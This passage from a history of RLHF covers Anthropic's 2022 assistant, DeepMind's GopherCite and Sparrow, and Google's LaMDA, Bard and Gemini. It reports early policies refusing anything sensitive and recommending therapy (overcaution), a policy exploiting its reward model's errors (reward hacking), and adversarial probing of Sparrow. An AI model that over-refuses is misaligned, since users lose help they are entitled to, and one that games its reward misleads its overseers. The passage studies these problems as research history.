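Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half to see when a policy was starting to exploit its reward model. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score its responses. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit errors specific to the first.

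OpenAI's earlier test for the same problem needed people to judge summaries from several policies. Anthropic's test needed no new labels, but it could miss mistakes shared by its two reward models, which had both learned from the same labelers. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

The researchers also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. When the divergence quadrupled, the total gain in reward roughly doubled.

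They explain it by considering a small change in the policy, of size δ. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't go below zero, so the start is the bottom of a curve, and close to the bottom the divergence grows in proportion to δ². The starting policy has had no training to maximize this reward, so there is no reason for the reward to be at a peak or a trough there, and it changes in proportion to δ. Putting the two together gives

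gain in reward ∝ √KL

The explanation holds only for small changes, so the pattern's persistence suggests that RLHF doesn't change the model very much. Bai and colleagues speculate that while the pattern holds, training may be selecting behavior the model already had, and that if it breaks, the model may have learned a new skill. They concede that the question may not be well defined.

### Costs for small models, gains for large ones

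Askell and colleagues had already found that their prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests and raised those of the two largest. RLHF also made small models worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. The one exception was a trivia test. Bai and colleagues warn that someone who studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much alignment reduces a model's abilities.

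InstructGPT scored lower on some tests after RLHF despite having 175 billion parameters, which doesn't fit a simple rule about size. The two labs' tests only partly overlapped, and Anthropic's didn't include translation, one of InstructGPT's weak points. The small models were also at a disadvantage because nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

RLHF also made large models better at programming if they had first been trained on code, even though the feedback contained almost no code. A good prompt, however, improved the same models slightly more.

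### The assistant that recommended therapy

Anthropic's two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the better response on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely solved this, especially for large models.

The policies were harder to fix. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they had collected the data. "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably scores well on a harmful request. A better response might explain what is wrong with the request and try to change the person's mind, which they call acting as a "hostage negotiator". But labelers had always chosen the more harmful response, so each conversation got worse, and the model rarely had examples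 of good answers beyond the first turn.

They partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other labs to have labelers choose the better response. OpenAI had put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT and left refusals for later, so it hadn't yet run into the problem on this scale. Anthropic soon tried another approach to harmlessness, using feedback from an AI system that followed written principles.

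### What the founders brought with them

According to Anthropic's contribution statement, Dario Amodei "led efforts to build and test the RL infrastructure", and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Both had co-written the 2017 paper, which is enough to conclude that RLHF came to Anthropic through people who had already worked on it.

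They didn't bring a finished system, though. Only these two of the paper's 31 authors had co-written any of the 2017, 2019 or 2020 preference papers, while eight had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan conceived and led the project, Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse wrote the PPO code. Some training runs became unstable, and the group wrote that "we do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models".

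That admission is surprising from a company whose chief executive, Amodei, describes himself on his website as the co-inventor of RLHF. But he was one of the two authors whom OpenAI's 2020 paper does not include in its project team, and nobody from that team is an author of Anthropic's paper. The people with the most recent hands-on experience of RLHF on language models had stayed at OpenAI or gone elsewhere. Amodei and Brown probably brought a conviction that the method would work and a good idea of what to build, and their new colleagues had to learn the details.

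They took some of those details from published work. Bai and colleagues say they follow the approach of OpenAI's 2020 paper, which Amodei had co-written. They also used the reward model's raw score as the reward because earlier work had done so, though they could see no good reason for it.

Four people outside Anthropic, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu, commented on a draft. Leike was then leading OpenAI's alignment team, and Hilton and Wu had worked on WebGPT and InstructGPT. Leike and Wu had also commented on the 2021 paper, and Christiano had discussed that work with the Anthropic team. Comments on a draft usually come too late to shape the experiments, but these show that researchers at the two companies were still sharing work before publication.

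### What Anthropic gave away

Ideas also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper adopted the criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" and credited Anthropic's paper for them. The criteria may also have reached OpenAI in other ways, since Askell was an author of both papers, and Leike and Wu had read a draft of Anthropic's paper before InstructGPT came out.

Anthropic also turned the criteria into a public test of about 200 comparisons. Google researchers working on PaLM, a large language model, gave the test to people, who averaged 75%. Anthropic's reward model scored 86%.

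Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the 2022 paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. Bai and colleagues argue that all developers should share such data, because outsiders can't check safety claims if each organization keeps its knowledge to itself. They note that companies may cite users' privacy as a reason not to share, and propose keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. They also suggest that an independent organization could create its own dataset and give more of society a say in it.

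The criticism applies to InstructGPT, whose prompts came largely from customers and whose comparisons OpenAI kept private. Sharing was easier for Anthropic, which had paid people to hold the conversations and was not yet selling a model. Bai and colleagues say that the risk of misuse does not seem to be a reason to withhold alignment data. But in the same paper they warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the reward and train a harmful one, and they cite OpenAI's overnight accident of 2019.

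By March 2022, Dario Amodei no longer thought the method needed promoting. That month, he told the Future of Life Institute that several organizations were already working on it, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

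## 2019 to 2022: DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow

Half of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind, but the company's main language systems trained with RLHF, GopherCite and Sparrow, did not appear until 2022. GopherCite answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Sparrow does the same in conversation and was also trained to follow a list of rules.

### A late start on language

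Part of the delay came from DeepMind's priorities, since language had only a small place in its 2018 plan. DeepMind also needed a large language model, and it trained one, Gopher, in November and December 2020. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind published the details a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021).

Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 plan, joined OpenAI in early 2021, just as DeepMind had a model to work with. He and the other two DeepMind researchers on the 2017 paper, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, did not co-write either the GopherCite or the Sparrow paper. The person on both papers with earlier experience of the method was Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

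Irving had co-written the 2018 Atari paper and OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models. He was still presenting OpenAI's research in April 2019 (Irving, 2019, *Safety at OpenAI*), and the language model paper listed him at OpenAI that September. He must have joined DeepMind by about the end of 2020, because he helped design Gopher's training, so he and Leike probably overlapped. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he led the Reflection team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind. The DeepMind team covered both language models and the safety of artificial general intelligence more broadly, according to LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*.

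### Facts for a debate to rest on

In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving said that at OpenAI he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had worked out safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models, then turned to language models to test them. He said he continued this work at DeepMind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he credited Amodei and Christiano with ideas about safety that he picked up when he joined OpenAI.

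His long-term aim was still debate between AI systems, with a person as judge. The systems would break an argument into smaller claims until they reached some that the judge could check. GopherCite was meant to let the judge check more claims, by quoting sources for facts the judge didn't know offhand.

Irving had also changed his mind about summarization. OpenAI had chosen it partly because a summary seemed to depend only on the article. But a good summary may use outside information to explain jargon or convert a currency. He wanted a system that people could ask about anything and that could look up what it needed.

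Rae and colleagues, including Irving, argued that developers should deal with many harms after pretraining, because mistakes are quicker to fix then and what counts as harmful depends on the use. A translation model, for example, may have to preserve toxic language that a chatbot should avoid. Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can also make a model worse at recognizing it, which is a problem if a copy of the model will later judge other models' outputs.

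### Answers with a quotation attached

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher to write an answer, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. A program sends the user's question to Google Search and gives Gopher the results. As Gopher writes the quotation, the software can restrict it to text that appears word for word in the source. A labeler then has only a few lines to check.

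The team showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that labelers judged good, rather than paying people to write example answers. They ran supervised fine-tuning on these for only 60 updates to preserve the model's general abilities. Even without the software's restriction, the model now quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

Labelers compared 33,242 pairs of answers. They also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. Menick and colleagues kept only labelers who agreed with the researchers on 85% of a test set, a policy closer to OpenAI's in 2020 than to Anthropic's. The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and, like the labelers, was given the quotation without the rest of the page.

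For reinforcement learning, the team used A2C and minimized

(1 − α) × (A2C loss) + α × (KL divergence from the fine-tuned model)

After dividing by 1 − α, α/(1 − α) plays roughly the same role as β in OpenAI's formula. The team ran the full cycle of data collection and training four times on short factual questions, then twice on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

Irving also tried to reduce the number of labels needed. He and Adam Gleave returned to the 2017 idea of using disagreement among several reward models to choose which comparisons people should label, but on language models the disagreement was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. Irving told Filan that this may be partly because the reward models all start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining several large models separately would cost far too much.

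The table shows how often labelers found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported.

| Version | Short factual questions | "Explain Like I'm Five" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 75% | 67% |

In the last two rows, the reward model picked the best of several answers (16 answers for the reinforcement learning version on the Reddit questions). Picking answers this way helped more than reinforcement learning did. With only 115 and 121 questions in the two sets, the margins of error are between about six and eight percentage points, so it is unclear which of the two best versions did better on factual questions. Answers and passages chosen by people scored about 84% on the factual questions.

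GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score is low. When it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the best figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues found no improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, because a page about a fictional world can support a claim that isn't true in the real one. Filan objected that the training rewards convincing evidence, whether or not the model based its answer on it. Irving replied that one quotation was never meant to be enough, and that it should eventually be possible to challenge it with other quotations, as in a debate.

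### Was it a copy of WebGPT?

Three months earlier, OpenAI had published WebGPT, which also backed its answers to Reddit questions with quotations from the web.

Menick and colleagues call WebGPT "partly concurrent" and say it came out while they were developing GopherCite. This is credible, since six rounds of labeling and training would be hard to fit into the three months between the two papers. The systems also search differently, with WebGPT writing its own queries and GopherCite submitting the user's question unchanged. The DeepMind team knew about WebGPT by the time they wrote their paper, which cites it for details such as counting a tie as half a win.

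GopherCite probably resembles WebGPT because both built on the same research. Menick and colleagues say their approach follows the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers from 2019 and 2020, which WebGPT's developers also built on.

### Twenty-three rules

Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Irving described Chinchilla as stronger than Gopher at a quarter of the size. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave Chinchilla a prompt showing good conversations, then trained it to be helpful, correct and harmless.

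They divided these goals into 23 short rules, including rules against making threats, claiming to have feelings and offering financial advice. With the prompt, Chinchilla rarely wrote anything harmful unless someone provoked it, so the researchers drew the harm rules from published research instead of from its failures. They also consulted a legal expert at DeepMind. They describe the list as a test of the method and say it would need much more work before real use.

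Labelers read unfinished conversations and chose the best next statement. To teach Sparrow when to search for evidence, some comparisons included two options with search results and two without. Labelers also did adversarial probing, in which they received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and marked whether they had succeeded.

The researchers tested whether separate rules were useful by comparing them with a single instruction not to say anything harmful. Labelers probing for harm in general seldom tried to get financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example. Labelers also agreed more about whether a conversation had broken any specific rule (0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was harmful (0.37).

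Specific rules also made better training data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a model that scored each rule separately identified the one that broke it 85% of the time, or 81% with half the training data, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. General probing was still useful because it turned up at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

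### Separate scores for preference and rules

Anthropic had trained one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Glaese and colleagues kept the two kinds of judgment apart.

Their preference reward model extended the Bradley–Terry rule to several options in the same way as OpenAI's 2019 project. The researchers added a random response from elsewhere in the data to each comparison, which taught the model to give off-topic answers low scores. Labelers could also mark every option as bad, and training then pushed the scores of all those options below zero. Comparisons alone can't do this, because they show only which answer is better.

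A single rule reward model covers all the rules. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because each rule gets its own estimate, developers can change how much each rule counts without collecting the data again.

### Sparrow talks to itself

Anthropic had trained its policy by having it write single replies to conversations that labelers had already held. DeepMind also had Sparrow continue its own conversations. A program picked an unfinished conversation from a pool, Sparrow wrote the next statement, and the reward models scored it. If the statement was valid and scored well enough, the longer conversation went back into the pool for Sparrow to continue later, up to a limit of 12 statements. Sparrow wrote the user's statements, the assistant's replies and the search queries.

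Each conversation began with a Reddit question, part of a labeler's conversation, or a hostile question generated by Chinchilla. The hostile questions came from a project, with Irving as last author, that used one language model to find another's failures. Irving told Filan that the code for training on human preferences could also train the attacking model, with little change beyond the reward.

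When Sparrow generated the assistant's turns, its reward combined the preference score, the average rule score, and programmed rewards for short, valid statements. The team again used A2C and a KL penalty. A2C came out of DeepMind's research, and the 2017 paper had used it on Atari games.

Training Sparrow required keeping five versions of Chinchilla in memory at once, including the reward models and the frozen copy for the KL penalty. To save space, the researchers left the bottom 64 of its 80 layers unchanged and shared them among all five. Each version had its own top 16 layers, about 14 billion parameters. This meant storing roughly 126 billion parameters instead of 350 billion. Because the shared layers never changed, Sparrow avoided the problem that had led OpenAI to separate its policy and value networks in 2020.

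### Choosing among eight answers

Sparrow generates eight answers to each message, four with search results and four without, and shows the user the one with the highest combined score:

score = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r_avg)) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the answer's preference score, r_avg is the average preference score on a set of test data, and each p is the estimated probability that the answer follows one of the n rules. The first part is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler would prefer this answer to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the p values.

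Suppose there are 23 rules. Answer A scores one point above average on preference, but has a 10% chance of following one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the others. Answer B is average on preference and has a 99% chance of following each rule.

- A: 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66
- B: 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.50

A wins, although it very probably breaks a rule. With this many rules, the geometric mean reduces the effect of one serious violation, so an attractive answer can still win despite it. B would have won by a wide margin if the probabilities had been multiplied without taking the root.

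### Fewer broken rules, more bias

Labelers got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations, much less often than Chinchilla with only a prompt. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, labelers found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning added little to this figure, since the supervised model reached 76% and the prompted model reached 71% when it also chose among eight answers.

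The researchers also trained versions with different rewards, without search or selection. Training on preference alone made answers more popular but also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule reward or training on hostile conversations reduced the violations, and doing both worked best. Anthropic had found a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Sparrow did no better on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. To protect labelers from distressing material, they had collected less data on these rules. Web searches could turn up convincing support for medical claims or even stereotypes. Many of the people choosing the best answers had never done the rule task, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

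Reinforcement learning increased some biases. The researchers scored models from −1, for always going against stereotypes, to 1, for always following them. On Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions where the correct answer was "I don't know", the score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because the model had become more willing to guess. A rule about individual statements can't easily prevent this kind of bias. For example, a model might never insult women scientists but still rarely mention any when asked about notable scientists.

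The rules also didn't carry over well to new tasks. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team had also trained a version on poetry. That version still avoided racism when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

### One author in 34

Sparrow's training differed from that of the other two labs' assistants at almost every step.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
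|---|---|---|---|
| First examples | Answers written by labelers | Invented conversations in a prompt | A prompt, then the model's own well-rated answers |
| Feedback on harm | Part of the overall ranking | Labelers chose the more harmful reply | Labelers tried to break one rule |
| Reward model | One for all feedback | One for all feedback | Separate models for preference and rules |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | A2C |
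| Web evidence | No | No | Yes |

Glaese and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 paper for the practice of repeatedly collecting comparisons on improved models, and they compare their use of reinforcement learning to Anthropic's. They borrowed Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods didn't address honesty directly. Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, commented on a draft. Google had already used labels for individual rules in its chatbot LaMDA, but it didn't use them to reduce violations of each rule, and it didn't use reinforcement learning.

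Irving is the only one of Sparrow's 34 authors who had co-written any of the 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers. The contribution statement credits him with work on retrieval, evaluation and data collection, and names him as one of three supervisors. It doesn't list him among the designers of the reinforcement learning or either reward model. Of the two technical leads, Nat McAleese worked on the reinforcement learning and both reward models, and Amelia Glaese worked on the reinforcement learning and the rule reward model.

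Sparrow therefore relied on both Irving and published papers. DeepMind had helped invent RLHF, so it hardly needed to learn about the method from Irving. Tobias Pohlen, who also co-wrote the 2018 Atari paper, was still at DeepMind and helped with the software that ran the language models.

Irving's influence is clearer in the team's choice to build a dialogue system. Glaese and colleagues write that they chose dialogue partly to gain experience for later building AI systems that would discuss an answer with people and help them judge it. That was the idea behind debate, a method Irving had been working on at OpenAI.

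## 2021 to 2024: Google's route from LaMDA to Gemini

In 2022, Google had another chatbot besides Sparrow. This was LaMDA, which researchers outside DeepMind had built and Google had announced in 2021. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described its training in *LaMDA* (January 2022). The chatbot learned from human ratings, but without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Just over a year later, Google was using RLHF on Bard, its response to ChatGPT, and it then used the method on Gemini.

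### Grading one reply at a time

The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, and its pretraining text included more than a billion public conversations. Labelers then chatted with the model, and other labelers judged each reply separately by answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to a few questions.

For quality, five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting. A reply passed each test if at least three of them said yes, but one that wasn't sensible automatically failed the other two. Sensibleness alone would have been an easy test, since a program that only ever says "I don't know" or "Ok" can pass it 70% of the time.

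To collect safety data, labelers chatted with the model normally, raised sensitive topics or tried to make it misbehave. Three other people then checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a standard such as "sensible", and a rating of 1 or 0, which the model learned to generate. The same model could then write replies and judge them. Judging took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply.

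To answer a user, LaMDA generated several candidate replies. The system discarded any with a low predicted safety rating and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the chance that the reply passes that test. Suppose reply A is sensible but dull, with estimates of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1. Reply B is witty but may not make sense, with estimates of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9.

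- A: 3 × 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.45
- B: 3 × 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.0

A wins, but with equal weights B would have won by 2.2 to 1.55.

The ratings also had some influence on how LaMDA wrote. The model scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from its pretraining data, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 800,000 that scored well. LaMDA was still learning by imitation, because it never received a reward for its own replies.

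The third standard was groundedness, meaning that known sources support what a reply claims about the world. For this standard, besides giving ratings, labelers looked up the model's claims with a search tool and rewrote its replies. LaMDA learned to imitate the searches and the corrections. In one conversation, it drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. That is very unlikely, because Miró had been active for more than 50 years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched twice, found no support for the claim, and instead told the user that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement.

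The finished model's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. LaMDA wrote more interesting replies than crowdworkers, though the researchers note that the crowdworkers had little incentive to be interesting. It remained worse than people on safety and groundedness. Without fine-tuning, larger models were hardly any safer than smaller ones.

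In another test, the model had to play Mount Everest and teach people about the mountain. Labelers found 65% of LaMDA's messages helpful, compared with 18% for a version that was only pretrained.

These gains needed less than 0.001% as much labeled data as pretraining used. Choosing the best of several generated answers had also worked better than reinforcement learning in OpenAI's WebGPT, so Google had no obvious technical reason to switch to it in early 2022. The LaMDA team knew about WebGPT, but their summary of it covers only how it learned to imitate people.

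LaMDA's approach had drawbacks. The system had to generate several replies for every one it showed. Yes-or-no labels also don't show which of two acceptable replies is better, as a comparison does. The researchers regretted merging all the safety objectives into one score, because they couldn't give some objectives more weight than others. Sparrow later addressed that problem by using separate rules.

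### Bard and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Less than a month later, Google's management issued a "code red", according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

Google announced Bard in February 2023 and ran it on a small version of LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google promised that Bard's answers would meet a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness", the same three standards as in the LaMDA paper. 9to5Google, citing CNBC, reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, emailed employees asking them to correct Bard's bad answers by rewriting them. The instructions said that "Bard learns best by example". Rewritten answers are data for supervised fine-tuning, rather than the comparisons between answers typically used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

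*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced on March 21 that Google was opening Bard to people in the US and the UK. An MIT Technology Review article from the same day, republished by SecurityInfoWatch as *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), reports that Google had fine-tuned Bard with RLHF, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Google gave few other details, because language models had become valuable intellectual property. It didn't say who ran the training or where the comparisons came from.

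The same article reports that Google had been working on Bard for "a few months". That would mean the project started around the time of ChatGPT's release, though some Google researchers could have been working on RLHF earlier.

Google later moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2, a newer language model. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) refers to an "older post-training recipe" for that version but doesn't explain it. In the team's comparison in five languages, raters preferred a version of Bard that used Gemini Pro to the PaLM 2 version by between 0.1 and 0.17 points on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

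The team also asked both versions for a credible website claiming that the Earth is flat. The PaLM 2 version wrote the page and described a wall of ice around the Earth's edge. The Gemini version objected that the page would spread misinformation and suggested labeling it if it was satire. Because Gemini was also a newer pretrained model, these comparisons don't isolate how much the new recipe contributed to the improvement.

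### Two alternatives to the standard recipe

During 2023, Google's researchers also published methods that changed or removed parts of RLHF. *SLiC-HF* (2023), from May, used human comparisons but no reinforcement learning. It started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and minimized

max(0, δ − log P(preferred) + log P(rejected)) − λ log P(reference)

Each P is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. The first part is a penalty that falls to zero once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. With a margin δ of 1, it must be about 2.7 times as likely. The usual log loss for the Bradley–Terry rule never quite reaches zero. The second part, weighted by λ, encourages the model to keep giving high probability to a reference answer. This helps limit how far the model changes, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without keeping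 a frozen copy of the model in memory.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (September 2023) kept reinforcement learning but replaced the human labelers with a language model that reads two answers and chooses the better one, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A colleague warned the team about position bias, in which the model's choice depends on the order of the two answers. The team also tried asking a language model for a score directly. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* concludes that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, but that any bias in the AI judge can carry over into the model it trains.

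The RLAIF paper's acknowledgments credit 11 people with designing and building the project's reinforcement learning software. None of them co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and ten are listed as Gemini contributors. Google therefore had people outside the Sparrow team who could build such a system, although the contributor list doesn't show whether Gemini used their software.

### Google Brain and DeepMind merge

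On April 20, 2023, Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called it the company's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. Hassabis wrote in his announcement for Google DeepMind (2023) that he, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Jeff Dean and James Manyika had already been coordinating "over recent months". DeepMind's researchers could therefore have helped with Bard before the merger, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

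Google staffed Gemini with people from across the company, including the Bard team. The table lists some of the people who led its post-training, along with earlier projects they had worked on.

| Role on Gemini | Person | Earlier project |
|---|---|---|
| Overall post-training lead | Slav Petrov | PaLM 2 |
| Lead, instruction tuning | Melvin Johnson | PaLM 2 |
| Lead, human data | Amelia Glaese | Sparrow |
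| Co-lead, fine-tuning | David Silver | AlphaGo |
| Co-leads, reinforcement learning techniques | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser | AlphaGo |
| Co-leads, research for the Gemini app | Ed Chi, Heng-Tze Cheng | LaMDA |
| Co-lead, fine-tuning for the Gemini app | YaGuang Li | LaMDA |

The people in charge of reinforcement learning had years of experience with the method from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Learning from human feedback was different, because a game of Go has a clear winner and needs no labelers to judge it.

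### How Google trained Gemini

The Gemini Team describes training with the same main stages as InstructGPT's. The team first collected prompts from vendors, licensed sources and language models. For supervised fine-tuning, experts wrote some answers and a model wrote others, which people sometimes revised or reviewed.

Labelers then compared answers and also gave feedback on individual ones, so Gemini's reward models could learn from both. The team found that the value of the data depended heavily on which prompts they chose and how they generated the candidate answers. This makes sense for comparisons, because a reward model can't learn much from a choice between two nearly identical answers or two terrible ones.

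As the policy improved through reinforcement learning, it reached the limits of what the reward model could judge, so the team collected new data to improve the reward model and repeated the process. Anthropic had done much the same in roughly weekly rounds. Gemini's model card also mentions changes to the architecture to support "multi-objective reward models", but doesn't list the objectives.

The Gemini Team reports one direct measurement of RLHF's effect. On questions about images, raters preferred a model with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to one with supervised fine-tuning alone by 0.223 points, on the same scale as the Bard comparison. That gap is larger than the one between the PaLM 2 and Gemini versions of Bard in any of the five languages.

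For safety, the team defined about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and ungrounded medical advice. Policy experts and language models wrote prompts likely to produce harmful answers, and automated attacks found others. To create good answers to these prompts, the team used a method "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had published in December 2022. They gave a language model parts of Google's content policy as principles, then had it revise answers and choose among several versions. The principles included not taking sides on controversial subjects such as elections.

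Labelers also compared responses to harmful prompts, and the team added these comparisons to the reward model's general training data. The team ran into the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had described, since "I cannot help with that" is harmless but not helpful. Text-only safety examples failed to protect the model when a harmful request included an image, so the team had to create new examples with images.

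These details aren't enough to reproduce the training. The Gemini Team doesn't give the number of demonstrations or comparisons, the size of the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and doesn't mention a KL penalty. OpenAI also kept its InstructGPT data private, but it disclosed all of this information.

In July 2024, when Gemini 1.5 was Google's newest model family, Manyika and Hsiao's *An overview of the Gemini app* described the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and RLHF. It also explained that when someone uses the app, Gemini drafts several answers, a safety check removes any that break Google's policies, and the app shows the highest-ranked of the rest. This is very close to LaMDA's procedure. Google had added RLHF while continuing to filter and rank answers, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still reported improvements to the data for all three training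 stages.

### Did Sparrow become part of Gemini?

Gemini's contributor list includes the names of 23 of Sparrow's 34 authors, although one name, Fan Yang, is common enough that it could belong to someone else. Glaese, one of Sparrow's two technical leads, was in charge of human data on Gemini. Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, also Sparrow authors, led the overall Gemini program.

However, a name on this list can mean very little. The Gemini Team lists Geoffrey Irving as a "contributor", which it defines as someone who was only partially involved. Irving is also the only person on the list who co-wrote any of the 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers. Nat McAleese, Sparrow's other technical lead, isn't listed.

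The two systems' designs don't settle the question either. Gemini's multi-objective reward models resemble Sparrow's separate scores for preference and rules, but LaMDA had also scored several qualities separately. The Gemini Team also added safety comparisons to the general reward model's data, which is closer to what Anthropic did. The team's account of post-training and safety cites Sparrow only for the setup of a bias test.

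Sparrow's researchers must have brought what they had learned to Gemini, and Glaese was well placed to use it. But no public document shows that Sparrow's code, comparisons or rules went into Gemini. There is even less evidence linking Sparrow to Bard, because Google has published no comparable list of the people who trained Bard.

### What made Google change

ChatGPT's success best explains when Google released a chatbot trained with RLHF. Google already had information about the method, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both described it in detail by April 2022 and DeepMind published Sparrow that September, but it had chosen not to release a chatbot trained this way. It did so less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. SecurityInfoWatch quotes Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, as saying that Google was "definitely compelled" to respond once Microsoft had put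 ChatGPT into Bing.

Competition can't explain how Google learned to do RLHF. The evidence that it learned from published work is stronger than the evidence that it learned from people moving from DeepMind. When the Gemini Team introduces RLHF, it cites Anthropic's 2022 paper, and it cites InstructGPT among its sources for supervised fine-tuning. The 2017 paper isn't in the reference list. The team also acknowledges adapting Constitutional AI and explains which part of the method it used, which is stronger evidence than a plain citation.

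Still, Google had owned one of the two labs behind the 2017 paper all along, so its researchers could ask colleagues about things that other companies had to work out from papers. Such conversations rarely leave a record, so it is unclear whether Bard's team learned RLHF from colleagues, from papers or from both. RLHF reached Gemini by both routes, since Glaese had a documented leading role and the team also drew on Anthropic's published work.

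## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT, and adoption at Meta, xAI and other labs

Meta, xAI and Mistral all had to match ChatGPT. Meta had no part in the 2017 paper, and xAI and Mistral didn't exist until 2023, so these companies are a better test than Google of how far the method could spread through published papers.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Labelers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took conversations between labelers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages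 at random, generated several alternatives and had labelers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

Anthropic had already collected its comparisons from conversations, so its data and OpenAI's now looked more alike. OpenAI didn't say how many labelers, conversations or comparisons it used for ChatGPT, though it had given such figures for InstructGPT.

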